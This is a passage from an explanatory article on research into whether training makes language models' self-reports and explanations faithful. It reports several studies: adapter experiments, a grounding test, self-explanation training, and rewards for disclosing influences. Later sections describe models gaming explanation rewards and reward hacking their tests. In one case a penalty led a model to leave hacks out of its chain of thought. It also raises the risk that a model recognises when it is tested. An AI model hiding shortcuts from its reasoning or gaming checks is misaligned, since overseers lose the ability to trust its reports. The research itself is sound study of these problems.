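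Two experiments support this idea. In the first, the researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another and noted where the choices and reports changed. At the later stage of training, the changes came five or six layers earlier in the network, so the preferences had apparently moved closer to the input.

The other experiment used a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters, which had given unfaithful reports when the researchers trained all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between used and reported weights was zero or negative, so the number of trained layers can't explain the improvement. Developers may be able to make some self-reports more faithful just by choosing which layers to train.

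The delay between good choices and good reports doesn't occur in every model. In Google's Gemma 4 models, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. Across 15 training runs, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model achieved both accurate choices and accurate reports. The faithful Gemma model the researchers examined did store its preferences in early layers, though.

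Letting the largest Qwen model reason in writing before it reported kept its reports fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have imagined a few choices and worked out the weights from them, but the experiment doesn't show how it arrived at its reports.

### A test for grounding

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce the choice should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 new characters. For each character, they trained two small adapters on the same data, one for the 1,000-step model and one for the 3,000-step model. Both versions chose well, but only the 3,000-step version reported its preferences accurately.

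They then estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. This gives two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, which they compared by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose an adapter has three parts that contribute 4, 3 and 0 to the choices. If they contribute 3, 4 and 0 to the reports, the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If they contribute 0, 3 and 4, it is 9/25, or 0.36.

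The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the choices and the reports both depended most on layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the reports still depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49, which runs too late for a mechanism in layer 38 to use.

These contributions are only estimates, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

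The test has the unusual advantage that nobody has to understand the report, so it would work even if the model answered in code. But users can't yet use it to decide whether to trust a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlap. The standard deviation among the faithful models was 0.26, so some of them scored no higher than a typical unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through an ungrounded process.

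The comparison also uses one model for all 32 faithful adapters and another for all 32 unfaithful ones, so the similarity scores might reflect some other difference between those two models. A further test avoided this problem by using 100 characters within the 1,000-step model alone. Characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38. This is much weaker evidence that the score measures grounding.

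### Learning from experiments on the network

A heart-disease model has no planted weights, but researchers can run experiments on it and use the results as training examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question:

- **What does this part of the network respond to?** If a pattern of activations appears for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is "city names".
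- **What happens if these activations change?** The researchers gave a model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model being trained had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
- **What happens without this part of the input?** The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to an exam question. The model being trained had to predict whether the answer would change if they removed the hint, and to what.

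Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about itself, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same questions about Qwen. For the first two kinds of question, the model being trained also received the relevant activations as input. The table shows how often the predictions were completely right.

| Model giving the explanation of Qwen3-8B | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
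| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Without training, Qwen almost always predicted that removing the hint would make no difference. Training greatly improved these predictions, and it helped more when Qwen explained itself. This extends the comparison that Binder's team made for predictions of a model's own answers.

However, Qwen's large advantage on hints may come from being better than Llama at simulating how Qwen would answer without the hint, rather than from knowing what the hint did. The question about changed activations is harder to answer by simulation, and Qwen's advantage there was smaller.

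A model wasn't necessarily the best at describing parts of its own network. When Li and colleagues tested descriptions of parts of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, and those of its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how well the researchers had first matched its activations to those of the smaller model. The important factor seems to be how similar the models' activations are. A close relative with access to a model's activations can explain some of them as well as the model itself can, so these results fall short of strict privileged access.

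Self-explanation did have a practical benefit, which was that it needed less training data. With only 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own. These examples take a lot of work to produce because each needs its own analysis of the network.

Calling this self-explanation is also not quite accurate, because the researchers trained the model to explain an unchanged copy of itself. A heart-disease model trained this way would learn to describe the model as it was before training, and the training might have changed how it diagnoses patients. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the original model for diagnoses and the trained copy only to explain them.

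### Rewarding a mention only when it matters

Answering a direct question about a hint is different from volunteering it in an explanation. Cheah and colleagues trained models to do the latter. One of their examples is about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model has to choose whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. A training step works as follows:

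1. The model answers the original question, say with "to be helpful".
2. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model answers the new question in a separate conversation. If it now chooses "to take credit", the word changed its answer.
3. In another conversation, the model sees the new question with its new answer and writes 16 explanations.
4. A program searches each explanation for the inserted word. An explanation that contains it earns 1 point, and one that doesn't earns 0. If the word had not changed the answer, the points would be the other way round.
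5. Training makes the explanations that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 explanations mention "secretly", the average score is 0.25, so those four are 0.75 above average and the other twelve are 0.25 below. If none mention it, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from this example.

The researchers inserted either random words or opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", that always favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the phi-CCT, the correlation between mentioning the insertion and being influenced by it, for models that trained on the same kind of insertion. The new datasets contained question types that were not in the training data, such as the yes-or-no puzzles about Aristotle's laptop.

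| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The training worked well for both models on the kinds of question it covered. On new kinds, the improvement nearly disappeared for random words. For opinions, it was modest in Llama and very large in Qwen.

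Opinions may transfer better because a simple rule works for them. If the teacher believes the answer is A and the model answers A, the opinion probably changed the model's answer, especially since A is wrong. If the model answers B, it probably didn't. Anyone who reads the conversation, including the model, can apply this rule by comparing the two letters. No such rule works for random words. The score of 0.69 is therefore good evidence that Qwen learned to disclose an influence, but weak evidence that it learned to detect one by introspection.

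Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. On familiar datasets, these yes-or-no responses had correlations above 0.5 with the truth. But when the same models had to explain their answers, they generally failed to mention the insertion and often gave generic explanations. A model can therefore learn to recognise an influence when asked about it and still leave it out of its explanations.

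### Ways to game the reward

A model that tried to collect points without explaining anything, by mentioning every insertion or none, would earn only 0.5 points on average, because the researchers made sure that half of the insertions changed the answer.

The researchers looked for two subtler tricks. A model could copy large parts of the question so that the inserted word would appear in its explanation, but they found no significant increase in copying. A model could also write less, since a short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident. The models did start to write shorter explanations, particularly when they mentioned no influence. This may be harmless, or it may remove context that a reader needs.

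A more serious problem is that the program only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word, not whether it says the word changed the answer. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the options include making sure the directions are accurate and giving them in an organized fashion. Llama originally chose the second, but switched to the first when the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized". After training on opinions, it explained that Remy would want to be concise and would not need to make sure the directions were accurate or give them in a "tutorially organized fashion".

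This explanation earned the full point because it contains "tutorially". But it doesn't mention that the odd word made Llama less likely to choose the option, and it even includes an argument against the answer Llama gave. A better reward would check whether the explanation correctly describes the word's effect, for instance by asking an observer to predict Llama's answer with the word removed.

The reward can also become outdated. Cheah and colleagues checked only once, before training, which insertions changed the model's answer. Training may alter the model's decisions so that a word that used to change its answer no longer does. The model would then be rewarded for describing how it used to decide. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened, and they suggest repeating the comparison at every step.

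Li and colleagues point out that developers could also train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. If the heart-disease model's explanation is that it ignores the day of the week, training could make that true. This would be good for patients, but the model would have learned nothing about itself.

### When training separates words from causes

Other kinds of training can unintentionally make explanations less faithful. Developers often reward a model for passing tests of its work. The model may then learn shortcuts, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases without solving the general problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers might try to discourage these shortcuts by punishing the model for describing them.

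Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if its written reasoning reveals a shortcut. An honest attempt that passes 40% of the time earns 0.4 points on average. A shortcut that always passes earns 0.5 if the model mentions it in its written reasoning and 1 if it doesn't. The reward therefore favours shortcuts that the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

Something like this happened at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the case, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to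 36.4% by the end.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the written reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

A model's explanation can stop matching the causes of its behavior even when training doesn't penalize honesty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to hack their tests. Some runs included a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. In these runs, the model still learned to hack, but its chain of thought described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the original model would have written about a genuine attempt,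 so this kind of text incurred the least penalty even as the solution changed.

These cases don't show that developers should never train on explanations. Google's penalty gave the model less reward for mentioning a real cause, whereas Cheah and colleagues gave it less for leaving one out. But their method requires knowing the real cause, which they could find for each insertion by asking the question again without the inserted text. When a developer can't run such an experiment, or rewards explanations only for how they read, the model can earn just as much reward for a convincing false reason.

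### What carries over to new situations

Developers can only check a small share of a model's explanations in training, so the value of the training depends on whether it also improves the explanations they don't check. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether their training improved reports about preferences they hadn't planted. They asked the models to make choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and to report the weights they used. Training on reports about the planted preferences raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

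This is the most promising sign of transfer, because the new preferences came from the models' ordinary training. But common sense can help the models guess these preferences, which it couldn't do when the weights were random. Anyone might guess that a poor man like Valjean cares about the price of cereal. Learning to use the scale correctly would also improve these reports. The models were still weighing five attributes of two options, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps a model explain a different kind of decision.

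Li and colleagues trained models to describe single features and found that some of what they learned carried over to describing a network's full activations at one point in a text. A good description predicts where in a text similar activations will occur, and the score is 100 times the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when it described its own full activations, and Qwen scored 21.1 when it described Llama's. Qwen had been much closer to Llama on single features, so a model's advantage in describing its own activations seems to be larger in unfamiliar cases. But Llama without this training scored 43.3 on the full activations when the researchers picked the best of five attempts, so the training added fairly little there.

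Transfer between different kinds of influence was weaker. Cheah and colleagues tested whether a model trained on inserted random words would also disclose the influence of inserted opinions, and vice versa. They report in the text that Llama reached a phi-CCT of 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, and they take this as a hint that it had learned a general link between influence and disclosure. In their table, however, 0.178 is the score on random words after training on opinions, and the score for the reverse is only 0.057. Either way, the effect is small, and Qwen didn't show it on the familiar datasets.

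Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general ability to introspect. The results so far mostly fit that description. The models learned to report a certain kind of fact about themselves, and did worse on facts less similar to those in their training.

This would limit what training could do for the heart-disease model. Developers could change the blood pressure or cholesterol in thousands of patient files, see when the diagnosis changes, and reward explanations that correctly name the cause. To find out whether the model had learned to explain itself in general, developers would have to leave some causes, such as age, out of the training and test the model on those. If its explanations were faithful about blood pressure but not about age, doctors could trust them only for the causes developers had already checked.

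The same files could be used to train a model's confidence in its explanations, which none of these studies attempted. The model would state the probability that a given factor had changed its diagnosis and be rewarded based on the Brier score, as agents have been for predicting their own success. It might at least learn to give a low probability when explaining a kind of cause that its training hadn't covered.

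Even then, somebody would have to keep running experiments. Li and colleagues write that people should always check a model's reports about itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, also pairs the idea of models that interpret themselves with procedures for validating their reports. Li and colleagues add that a model which understands its own workings better might also become better at deceiving people, for example by recognising when it is being tested. In that case, training would have improved the model's knowledge of itself without making its explanations more honest.
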